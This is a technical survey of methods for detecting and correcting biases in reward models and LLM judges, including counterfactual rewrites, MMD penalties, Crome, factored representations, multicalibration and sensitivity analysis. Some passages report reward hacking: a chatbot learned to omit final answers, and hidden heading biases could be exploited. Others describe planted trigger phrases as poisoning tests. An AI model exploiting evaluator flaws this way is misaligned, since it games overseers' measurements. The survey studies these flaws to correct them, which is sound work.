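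If a reward model gives A 2 points, B 1 point and the rewritten B 2.5 points, the Bradley–Terry formula puts A's chance of winning at 73% against B but only 38% against the rewrite. Training reduces the loss

loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B with jargon))

which is 0.97 here, compared with 0.31 for the original pair. A model that stopped rewarding jargon would bring the loss on the new pair down to 0.31. But a model that subtracted two points for jargon would do better still, with a loss of 0.05. Since the answer with jargon always loses, such pairs teach a model to dislike jargon, not to ignore it.

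To teach a model to ignore an attribute, a developer can pair two answers that differ only in that attribute and label them a tie. With d for the gap between their scores, the loss is

tie loss = −½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

The loss on a tied pair is lowest (0.69) when the two scores are equal and rises as they move apart in either direction, reaching 1.13 at a gap of two points. A model that gave every answer the same score would satisfy every tie, so the developer also needs pairs that train the model to score better answers higher. For example, one pair could contain answer A and a version of it that wrongly says yeast absorbs gas, with answer A labeled as the winner.

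### Retraining against five named biases

Bharadwaj and colleagues used one-sided pairs to counter five biases: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They traced some of these biases to the training data of the four reward models they tested. In that data, when only one of two answers used a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), the longer answer wins 56% to 63% of comparisons across open preference datasets, and reward models amplify this mild imbalance.

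For each bias, the researchers looked for training pairs in which neither answer showed it. GPT-4o then rewrote the rejected answer to add the bias, and the researchers fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of the resulting pairs. The table shows how often people and the original reward models preferred the biased version, and how fine-tuning changed the models, in percentage points.

| Bias | Models' preference | People's preference | Change in models' preference | Change in disagreement with people (95% interval) |
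|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
| Sycophancy | Slightly below people's | About 50% | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |

Before retraining, the models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, 40.6% for sycophancy and 12.6% for structure. After retraining, average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while accuracy on RewardBench, the general test, hardly changed. Only the improvements for jargon and vagueness are clearly larger than chance would explain. However, the confidence intervals are probably too wide, because their calculation assumes separate samples before and after retraining, but the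 models judged the same pairs both times.

The results for structure and sycophancy show the risk of training on one-sided pairs. Before training, the reward models favored lists about as much as people did and sycophancy slightly less. Training reduced both preferences anyway, and the models' disagreement with people rose slightly, perhaps by chance. LLM judges had more bias to correct, since they preferred the sycophantic version 75% to 85% of the time, but the researchers retrained only reward models.

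They also trained models against length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 pairs for each. Disagreement fell by 3.6, 15.1 and 17.9 points, nearly as much as with separate training, and RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9%. The researchers report no results for any retrained model on a bias it was not trained against.

### Penalising differences across a named attribute

Wang and colleagues avoid rewriting altogether. They sort existing answers into bins by a named attribute, such as length, and penalise the reward model if its scores are distributed differently from bin to bin. The training objective is

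Bradley–Terry loss + λ · Σ MMD(scores in bin m, scores in bin m′)

where the sum runs over pairs of bins and λ sets the strength of the penalty. MMD, the *maximum mean discrepancy*, searches a family of smooth functions for the one whose average differs most between two bins.

Comparing average scores alone would miss some differences. Suppose every short answer scores 5, while half of the long answers score 3 and half score 7. Both bins average 5, but a function that measures distance from 5 separates them. In practice, the squared discrepancy is a formula over pairs of scores:

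MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are random scores from one bin, b and b′ are random scores from the other, and k measures how close two scores are, for example k(u, v) = exp(−(u − v)²/8). For the short and long answers, this gives 1 + 0.57 − 1.21 = 0.35. The result would be zero if the distributions matched.

The penalty enforces independence, which is necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance. It would also penalise the imaginary judge that scores only completeness, even though that judge has no length bias.

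Wang and colleagues tested the penalty on four biases, each time measuring the same attribute they had penalised. For sycophancy, they added "Yes, you are right." to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. They then trained a chatbot against each reward model and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase on 92.7% of prompts. The penalty lowered this to 62.6%, or to 19.8% when they applied it separately within the preferred and rejected answers. This test would not have detected a chatbot that had switched to another flattering phrase.

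In film reviews where positive ratings went with a particular topic, the separate version reduced the bias but lowered accuracy from about 74% to 59%, while the simpler version raised accuracy to 88%. When the attribute was length, stronger penalties led the reward model to rank shorter answers higher. These experiments show that the penalty can weaken a bias someone has named and recorded for every answer, but they don't test whether it affects other biases.

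### Editing only what should matter

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* introduces Crome, a method that needs no list of spurious attributes. The argument is that few qualities should affect a score, while the attributes that should not are numerous and largely unknown. It is therefore easier to list the qualities and edit along those. Crome builds its training data as follows:

1. Gemini 2.0 Flash names five qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy and completeness.
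2. It improves the rejected answer in one quality at a time, and the improved version becomes the winner over the original.
3. It worsens the preferred answer in one quality at a time, and the worsened version becomes the loser.
4. Two answers to one question are attached to an unrelated question and labelled a tie.

The rewritten answer wins in step 2 and loses in step 3, so a reward model can't do well just by favouring or penalising Gemini's writing. The ties in step 4 are meant to teach the model to ignore style. For example, if the question is who painted the *Mona Lisa* and both answers are about bread, neither should score higher for using bullet points. Discarding the pairs that an ordinary reward model already handled well left about 3.5 times as many examples as in the original data.

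Crome's developers tested the trained reward models on reWordBench, which alters the texts in RewardBench in ways that should not change which answer is better. The alterations include paraphrases, typos, extra quotation marks and irrelevant code, none of which they had targeted in training. The table shows accuracy for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B. RRM is an earlier method that adds answers taken from other questions.

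| Training | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 72.7% |

Crome scored higher on 21 of 23 alterations, which is good evidence of transfer to untargeted changes. But about half of its 12.7-point gain over ordinary training may reflect a general improvement, since it also gained 6.6 points on unaltered texts. The researchers measure robustness by the drop in accuracy between the two benchmarks, which was only modestly smaller for Crome (19.8%) than for RRM (21.5%). Many of the alterations also change both answers alike, so a reward model biased toward the added feature would often still pick the right one. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about resistance to noise than about style bias.

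Crome's largest gains over RRM on RewardBench were in safety (87.1% compared with 74.7%) and reasoning (94.4% compared with 87.3%). But in a version that scores each answer separately, Crome got 65.8% of difficult chat comparisons right, compared with 69.2% for RRM.

A theorem supports the method under idealised conditions. Suppose there are k qualities and ℓ spurious attributes, all either present or absent, and the true reward depends only on the qualities and on pairs of them. If each edit changes exactly one quality and nothing spurious, then no spurious attribute can explain by itself why one version won. With m edited pairs, the error in the estimated weights is at most proportional to

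1/k + √(log(k + ℓ) / m)

The second term depends on the number of spurious attributes only through a logarithm. With five qualities, increasing the number of spurious attributes from 100 to 10,000 about doubles the logarithm, so doubling the number of pairs would keep the term the same.

Real edits break these conditions. Making an answer more complete usually makes it longer, so the pair may also teach the model to reward length. The researchers acknowledge this and rely on the ties to correct it, but the theorem does not cover the ties. Ties under unrelated questions also do not rule out a style bias. A reward model could satisfy every tie by giving all irrelevant answers zero, and still add a point for bullets in relevant ones.

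The list of qualities can also introduce a bias. In the researchers' worked example, Gemini listed format as one of the five qualities and gave it a weight of 15%, which was reasonable because the user had asked for a table. If Gemini did the same for questions where format is irrelevant, Crome would train the reward model to have a style bias. The researchers leave open whether Crome would work against spurious attributes very different from those in its training data.

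### Splitting the representation

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (January 2026) also avoids naming spurious attributes, but it changes the reward model instead of the data. The model divides its internal representation of an answer into a causal part of 128 numbers and a non-causal part of 512, and computes the reward from the causal part alone. A decoder must rebuild the original representation from both parts, which discourages the model from discarding information. A small adversary is trained to predict the raters' choices from the non-causal part, and training adjusts that part until the adversary fails. Unlike removing a length direction from a finished model's activations, this method does not require anyone to specify length.

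The researchers compared their model with two methods that do target a specified attribute: Wang and colleagues' penalty, and ODIN, which gives length a separate score. In one test, they grouped answers to mathematics problems by length and measured how much the average reward varied between groups. In the other, they inserted the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected training answers, then added it at random to test answers.

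| Method | Variation of reward with length | Accuracy after planting the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 0.12 | 66.7% |
| Wang and colleagues' penalty | 0.09 | 67.1% |
| Factored model | 0.03 | 70.6% |

An ordinary reward model fell from 70.6% with clean data to 59.2% with the phrase, while the factored model fell only from 72.3% to 70.6%. The factored model thus resisted this attribute without any information about it, and did so better than the methods that had that information.

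The training objective does not explain why. The planted phrase helps predict which answer won, so keeping it in the causal part should improve the model's predictions, and the adversary pushes it out of the other part. A limit on how much information each part can hold may remove some cues, but the most predictive ones should survive. The researchers prove that their approach can recover the true causal part under certain conditions, but acknowledge that doing so from preference data alone remains an open problem in general. Until someone tests more attributes, the result is best read as a success on only the two tested so far.

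If raters consistently favoured length, the factored model would have no basis for treating it as spurious, because it learns what matters from the raters' choices. Crome instead gets its list of qualities from another language model, which might leave length out or might favour it too.

### When one bias replaces another

An evaluator that can no longer reward length may start relying on a feature that often accompanies it, such as headings. Lamparth, Fein and Kochenderfer (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that many corrections risk this kind of substitution and that ordinary tests can miss it. They prove that a successful correction, a substitution and an overcorrection can produce identical results on a fixed set of test answers, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer.

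Suppose two corrected reward models give the same score to every answer in a test set, but one of them adds a point for each heading after the tenth. No test answer has that many headings, so any statistic computed from the test set is the same for both models. A chatbot trained against the second model would soon learn to fill its answers with headings. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend tracking several biases at once in a chatbot's answers after it is trained against the corrected evaluator. They surveyed 30 published methods and found no method with enough reported evidence to show that it worked.

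The factored-model study shows how wide this gap can be. One of its comparison models, InfoRM, compresses its representation to filter out irrelevant information. On the mathematics test pairs, InfoRM was almost as accurate as an ordinary reward model (66.1% compared with 67.9%). But a chatbot trained against InfoRM solved only 48.0% of the problems, while one trained against the ordinary model solved 67.8%. The InfoRM-trained chatbot had learned to leave out the final answer. The chatbot trained against the factored model solved 74.0%, so the factored model probably had not acquired a new bias that seriously damages mathematical accuracy. A bias towards a certain style of correct solution would not show up in this figure.

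There are few direct measurements of one bias growing as another shrinks. Wang and colleagues penalised differences between demographic groups. When they applied the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers, their measure of implicit age discrimination fell from 0.261 to 0.060, but implicit gender discrimination rose from 0.181 to 0.264. They give no margin of error, so the rise could be noise. Another possible example is the NCSOFT reward model, which may have acquired a new penalty on complexity. Fein and colleagues found that recent reward models penalise length, but this is an overcorrection of length bias rather than a different bias replacing it.

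*RewardExplainer* comes closer to testing for wider effects. It fine-tuned three reward models on data built from the behaviours its method had discovered, such as padding and assertive wording. Their scores improved on two bias benchmarks, and their general ability held up on JudgeBench. For comparison, it trained other copies on the same amount of general preference data. However, an overall score on a bias benchmark can rise because the targeted biases shrank, even if another bias grew.

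Bharadwaj and colleagues already have most of what a more informative test would need. They trained a separate reward model against each of five biases and built a test for each bias, but they report only the five combinations where training and test match. The other 20 combinations would show, for instance, whether a model trained to dislike vague answers starts to favour dense technical ones. The tests would need more than their current 100 pairs each, because side effects of less than about ten points would be hard to distinguish from chance. None of the five tests covers self-preference, and adding one that does would show whether training against style bias also weakens an evaluator's preference for its own writing.

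## Can any guarantee cover a bias that was never measured?

Testing alone cannot provide such a guarantee. Suppose an evaluator f passes every test in some finite collection, and let S be the set of all texts in those tests, originals and edited versions alike. Now define a different evaluator f′:

f′(x) = f(x) + 2 if x is outside S and contains a metaphor

f′(x) = f(x) for every other text

The two evaluators assign the same score to each tested text, so f′ also passes every test. But under f′, adding a metaphor to an untested answer raises its score by two points. A tester could detect this bias by adding metaphors to new answers, but the larger set of tests would still be finite, so the same construction would work with another attribute.

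The argument shows that a guarantee needs an assumption as well as test results, not that hidden biases are likely. Even a test on a random sample of answers supports conclusions only about the kind of edit tested and the population sampled. A guarantee about unmeasured biases needs a stronger assumption, for example that these biases are no larger than the measured ones, or that they leave traces in data the tester already has.

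### Assuming that unknown biases are no larger than known ones

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, propose a way to limit how far a bias can move a judge's scores. They fix a batch D of answers and write f(D) for the list of scores that the judge gives them. A program then alters one answer in a way that should not matter, such as reformatting it, to produce a batch D′. The judge's *root-mean-square sensitivity* is

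Δ = √E[‖f(D) − f(D′)‖²]

where E averages over the random alterations and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. If one alteration in four shifts an answer's score by 2 points and the rest have no effect, the sensitivity is √(0.25 × 2²) = 1.

Feuer and colleagues then process the scores by pulling them towards a central value and adding random noise. With M(D) for the processed scores, the guarantee is

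P(‖M(D) − M(D′)‖ > τ) ≤ δ

For τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, this means at most a 1% chance that a random alteration of the measured kind, together with the noise, moves the scores by more than half a point.

They applied the method to Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena, with four judges that included GPT-4o-mini and QwQ-32B. They measured how sensitive the judges were to reformatting, and how far each judge's overall scores departed from its own scores on separate criteria. The processed scores kept a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings. (The abstract gives τ as 0.5 for these results, but the description of the settings gives 0.05.)

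The guarantee also covers unknown biases if their sensitivity is no larger than the Δ used in the calculation. If Δ is set to 0.3, the sensitivity measured for reformatting, the guarantee does not cover an untested preference for confident wording with a sensitivity of 0.6. The procedure does not check for larger biases, and Feuer and colleagues acknowledge that missing one would make the guarantee misleading. Such an omission is plausible, since the search by Arcuschin and colleagues left out an attribute that affected hiring at least as much as one it reported.

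The choice of Δ matters even for measured biases. Setting Δ to the largest measured sensitivity covers all of them, but Feuer and colleagues used a root-mean-square average in their experiments. For three biases with sensitivities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, that average is 0.3. A guarantee based on 0.3 holds for an alteration drawn at random from the three kinds, but not for the third kind alone.

The program also has to estimate Δ from a limited number of alterations, which can miss rare but large effects. Suppose one alteration in 1,000 shifts a score by 5 points. That alteration alone contributes 0.16 to the sensitivity, but a sample of 100 alterations would miss it 90% of the time. Feuer and colleagues recommend large samples or a safety margin.

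### A bound that leaves the bias in place

Even for measured biases, the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. The main theorem divides the tolerance τ into a part a for changes in the judge's own scores and a remainder for the noise. The probability of exceeding τ is then at most

δ = δ_B + Δ²/a²

where δ_B is the chance that the noise exceeds its share. For d scores, the theorem holds for any noise with a standard deviation above zero and up to

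σ_max = (τ − a) / √(2(d + 2√(d · ln(1/δ_B)) + 2 ln(1/δ_B)))

The noise has an upper limit but no lower one. Feuer and colleagues took the idea from differential privacy, where noise must be large enough to hide the influence of one person's data. In their theorem, the noise doesn't hide anything and is just another source of change in the scores that the proof has to account for.

As the noise shrinks to zero, δ_B can shrink to zero too, and a can take up the whole tolerance. What remains is

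P(‖f(D) − f(D′)‖ > τ) ≤ Δ²/τ²

This is a standard inequality about the unprocessed judge. Removing the noise makes the guarantee easier to obtain. For τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the published procedure needs a sensitivity below 0.035, while the version without noise needs 0.05 or less.

Pulling scores towards the centre has a similar weakness. This method replaces each score x with αx + (1 − α)μ, where μ is the centre and α is between 0 and 1. That multiplies the sensitivity by α, and Feuer and colleagues prove that a small enough α satisfies the guarantee for any tolerance above zero.

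Suppose a judge with sensitivity 1 adds two points for bullet lists. It gives a correct answer in plain prose 6 points and a wrong answer with bullets 7. With μ = 5 and α = 0.03, the scores become 5.03 and 5.06. The guarantee holds for τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, but the wrong answer still scores higher. In a batch of 500 answers, the most noise the theorem allows has a standard deviation of about 0.002, far too little to reverse a gap of 0.03. A leaderboard that ranks answers, or a developer who picks the best of several, would still get the same biased result.

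Feuer and colleagues interpret the narrower spread of the processed scores as a reduction in bias, and the high correlation with the original rankings as evidence that the useful signal survived. Shrinking the scores would produce both results whether the original rankings were fair or biased. They do not report whether the processed scores agree better with human verdicts.

A guarantee relative to the spread of scores would avoid this problem. If bullets add two points and the judge's scores for other qualities typically differ by one, the ratio is two to one, and shrinking all the scores doesn't change it. To meet a limit on that ratio, a developer would have to change how the judge responds to bullets.

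### Calibration within many groups at once

A different approach assumes that an unnamed bias leaves a pattern in the judge's disagreements with people. *A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) looks for such patterns using *multicalibration*. The judge reads two answers and gives a confidence f(X) that people would prefer the first. If the judge is calibrated, people prefer the first answer in 70% of the pairs where its confidence is 70%. Multicalibration requires calibration within many groups of pairs at once.

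Suppose a judge gives the first answer a 70% chance of being preferred in each of 200 pairs. In 100 of them the first answer is longer, and people prefer it in 60. In the other 100 the first answer is shorter, and people prefer it in 80. Across all 200 pairs people prefer the first answer 70% of the time, so the judge is calibrated overall. But it overrates the first answer by 10 percentage points when that answer is longer and underrates it by 10 when it is shorter.

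Let Y be 1 if people prefer the first answer and 0 if they prefer the second. The bias in a group g is the largest average error in any band B of the judge's confidence, such as 60% to 80%:

bias = max over B of |E[Y − f(X) | X is in g, f(X) is in B]|

The method, CaLLM, adjusts the judge's confidence after the judge has compared two answers. A language model turns each answer into an embedding, and CaLLM subtracts one embedding from the other and reduces the difference to between 4 and 32 numbers. These numbers and the judge's confidence form the *representation* of the pair. An algorithm then searches the representation for regions where the judge's confidence differs systematically from human votes, and corrects it there. The algorithm doesn't need to be told what the pairs in a region have in common, such as a longer first answer.

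### What the representation misses

The central theorem limits the bias that remains in any group, named or not. In each confidence band, the bias is at most

[α · s + P(B) · (λφ + ψχ)] / P(g and B)

where P(B) is the share of pairs in the band and P(g and B) is the share that are also in the group.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α · s | Calibration error that the correction leaves behind, where α is the permitted error and s a measure of sampling noise |
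| λ | Part of the judge's error that the representation does not capture |
| φ | Part of group membership that the representation does not capture |
| ψ | Error in the algorithm's approximation of the group from the representation |
| χ | Limit on the systematic error still visible in the representation |

The terms λ and φ are multiplied, so their product is small if either term is small. CaLLM can therefore correct a bias without being able to identify the group. On PKU, a dataset of safety-related prompts, the representation was no better than chance at predicting which answer's model came first alphabetically, but CaLLM still reduced the position error from 12.3% to 2.8%.

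However, the bias can be severe if the representation captures neither the group nor the error. The researchers prove this with a construction that works for groups of any size. For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs belong to an unnamed group, such as those where only the first answer warns of a side effect. People prefer the first answer in all 100 of these pairs and in 400 of the other 900. The judge is 50% confident every time, and the representation is identical for every pair.

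The judge is perfectly calibrated overall, since people prefer the first answer in 500 of the 1,000 pairs, but it is wrong by 50 percentage points in the unnamed group. Here λ is 0.167 and φ is 0.3, so their product is 0.05, the largest value the construction allows for a group of this size. The theorem's limit is 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5, which equals the actual bias. More human votes would not help, because the algorithm cannot distinguish the 100 pairs from the other 900.

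Naming the group solves the problem. If the tester adds a number to the representation that is 1 for pairs in the group and 0 for the rest, φ and ψ become zero, and only the calibration error remains:

bias ≤ α · s / P(g and B)

In the example, the algorithm could then raise the judge's confidence to 100% for the 100 pairs and lower it to 44% for the others. The limit is still looser for rare groups. With α = 0.01 and confidences near 50% in a single band, the limit is 1.6 percentage points for a group that makes up 10% of pairs and 5 points for one that makes up 1%.

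### Results with named and unnamed groups

CaLLM was tested with Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta, as the judge. When the groups were not named, CaLLM reduced the error by a median of about 64% for position bias, 60% for verbosity bias and 46% for family bias, compared with 36%, 22% and 31% for the best of the existing corrections. Naming the groups reduced the errors further. The table shows the results for verbosity, where the error is roughly the largest accumulated gap between the judge's confidence and the human verdicts in any length group.

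| Dataset | Pairs | Original judge | CaLLM | CaLLM with groups named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU | 73,900 | 22.5% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| Chatbot Arena conversations | 53,800 | 16.2% | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| PPE (multilingual votes) | 10,200 | 16.1% | 7.5% | 4.0% |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 13.1% | 5.2% | 4.7% |
| MT-Bench | 709 | 16.2% | 13.5% | 12.3% |

CaLLM had little effect on MT-Bench, which has too few pairs to learn much from. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, naming the groups usually helped too, but it made no difference to position bias on PKU and slightly increased the error on MT-Bench.

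The correction also raised the judge's accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on average. On PKU, accuracy rose from 63% to 69%. Simpler methods that used the same human labels, but calibrated the judge only overall, reached 64%, so access to labels doesn't explain the whole gain.

The remaining bias depends on the embedding. When the researchers replaced the judge's internal representation with a small general-purpose embedding model, verbosity errors rose on all five datasets, for example from 5.6% to 7.4% on PKU. They suggest that the judge's representation contains more direct information about length.

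The researchers also measured errors in 1,000 groups that nobody had named, and CaLLM reduced the largest error by a median of 52%. This is good evidence that the method can correct biases without a list of them. But the researchers formed these groups from embeddings of the prompts and answers, so every group reflects something the embeddings capture. If the embeddings barely capture redundant spacing, for example, both the correction and this test will probably miss a judge's preference for it.

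### Biases that the reference shares

CaLLM defines bias as disagreement with the human labels, so it cannot detect a bias that the judge shares with the labelers. Suppose labelers pick the longer of two equally good answers 65% of the time. By this definition, a judge with 65% confidence in the longer answer is unbiased, but one that ignores length and assigns it 50% is biased by 15 points. CaLLM would correct the second judge to 65%, which adds the labelers' preference for length. The risk is smaller on RewardBench, where the labels are manually checked judgments of correctness rather than votes.

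CaLLM also does not establish what causes a disagreement. Suppose a judge ignores both length and worked examples, while people like worked examples, which are more common in long answers. The judge will rate long answers lower than people do. CaLLM may then raise its confidence in long answers generally, including padded ones. The corrected judge would agree with people more often on ordinary answers, but padding an answer would now raise its score, which it did not do before. *A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* acknowledges that its notion of bias is not causal and suggests combining it with counterfactual tests.

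*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) avoids human labels by comparing several judges. It separates the variation that the judges' scores share into several factors. By default, it treats the strongest factor as quality and the others as biases, such as a shared preference for verbosity. Across 12 benchmarks, this reduced errors by up to 26.8% compared with existing ways of combining judges.

The default choice of factor fails if a shared bias is stronger than the judges' shared response to quality. If quality typically moves every judge's score by one point and a confident tone moves it by two, the method will mistake tone for quality. If all the judges respond to quality and tone in the same proportion, their scores depend only on a single combination of the two, and no analysis of those scores can separate them. The theory excludes this case by assuming that quality and the biases affect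 the panel in distinct patterns. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the choice of factor against a small set of human ratings when the default is in doubt, but those ratings could contain the same bias.

### How strong would an unmeasured trait have to be?

*Sensitivity analysis* calculates how strong an unmeasured bias would have to be to overturn a result. It does not identify or remove the bias. *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020), a standard source, starts from the formula for *omitted-variable bias*.

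Suppose a judge's score depends on authorship and on some trait Z of the answer that nobody has measured:

score = β · own + γ · Z + other terms

Here "own" is 1 for the judge's own answers and 0 for others, so β is the self-preference that the tester wants to know. A regression that leaves out Z estimates a different number:

estimate = β + γ · k

where k is how much more of Z the judge's own answers have, with the other variables held fixed. Cinelli and Hazlett summarise the error γ · k as the omitted variable's "impact times its imbalance".

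Z might be the use of concrete examples. If each unit of Z is worth 0.5 points and the judge's own answers have 0.4 more units of it, the regression will show 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 points of apparent self-preference even if β is zero. Those 0.2 points are not an effect of authorship alone, and whether they count as a bias depends on whether concrete examples make the answers better.

If a tester measures a self-preference of 0.3 points, the formula gives how much of it would remain after adjusting for different values of impact and imbalance.

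| Impact (points per unit) | Imbalance 0.2 | Imbalance 0.4 | Imbalance 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.30 |

An unmeasured trait with a weak influence on scores can explain a small self-preference effect. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found a typical self-preference of about 0.02 points after adjusting for human scores. A trait that raises scores by 0.05 points per unit would account for all of it, given an imbalance of 0.4 units between the evaluator's own answers and those of other models.

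Cinelli and Hazlett illustrate the reasoning with a survey from Darfur, in which people injured in attacks on their villages scored 0.097 higher on a 0-to-1 scale of favourable attitudes to peace. A critic might object that people in village centres were more likely to be injured and also had different attitudes. If injured people were 25 percentage points more likely to live in the centre, living there would have to raise the attitude score by about 0.4 to explain the result. Someone who knows the villages can judge whether that is plausible. A tester can do the same for a suspected trait of a judge's answers, but this is harder when nobody can say what the trait is.

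### Robustness without units

An unnamed trait has no natural unit, so Cinelli and Hazlett also express impact and imbalance as shares of variation. Their *robustness value*, in the words of *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026), is the "minimum strength that a confounder equally associated with treatment and outcome" would need to reduce the estimate to zero. A tester can compute it from ordinary regression output:

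RV = ½ (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), with f = |t| / √df

Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error, and df is the degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of observations.

Suppose a study of 400 answers finds self-preference with t = 4. Then f = 0.2 and the robustness value is 18%. An omitted trait that explains equal shares of the remaining variation in authorship and scores would have to explain at least 18% of each to account for the result. With 40,000 answers and the same t-value, f is 0.02 and the robustness value is 2%. The two results are equally significant statistically, but a much weaker trait could account for the one from the larger study. Collecting more answers makes an estimate more precise without making it more robust to omitted traits.

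The robustness value does not show whether such a trait exists. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) points out that data alone cannot even refute the assumption that omitted-variable bias is zero. Cinelli and Hazlett suggest using a measured variable as a benchmark, for example by arguing that no omitted trait is as closely related to authorship as length is. That argument requires knowledge of the subject and is hard to make for self-preference, because models differ in many stylistic habits, some of which may distinguish their answers better than length does.

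A more pessimistic calculation for such cases assumes that the omitted trait explains all the remaining variation in scores. In the study of 400 answers, the trait would then have to explain only 3.8% of the variation in authorship to eliminate the effect.

### Richer descriptions of a text

A tester might hope to leave out less by controlling for a detailed embedding of each answer. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* shows why this can backfire. When a tester estimates the effect of one attribute while controlling for a representation of the rest of the text, the omitted-variable bias is at most

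σ · ν · C_Y · C_D

where σ is the typical error in predicting scores from the attribute and the representation. The quantity ν is large when the representation nearly determines whether the answer has the attribute, because the tester then has few comparable answers with and without it. C_Y and C_D describe how much the omitted information would add to the predictions of the score and of the attribute. The tester has to choose both, since the data cannot supply them.

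Dividing the estimated effect by σν gives another robustness value. Suppose bullet lists appear to raise scores by 0.3 points. With a crude representation, σ is 1 and every answer is equally likely to have bullets or not, so ν is 2 and the robustness value is 0.15. A richer embedding reduces σ to 0.6, but it also predicts bullets with 95% probability for half of the answers and 5% for the rest, which raises ν to 4.6 and lowers the robustness value to 0.11. The conclusion about bullets is therefore easier to overturn, even though the richer embedding predicts scores better.

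Controlled edits reduce the imbalance between the answers being compared. If long answers in a dataset are 0.4 units more confident than short ones, and each unit of confidence raises the score by 0.5 points, a simple comparison overstates the effect of length by 0.2 points. If a rewriter lengthens answers and makes them only 0.1 units more confident, the error falls to 0.05 points.

Swapping only the author label reduces the imbalance to zero for every property of the text, including those that nobody has thought of.
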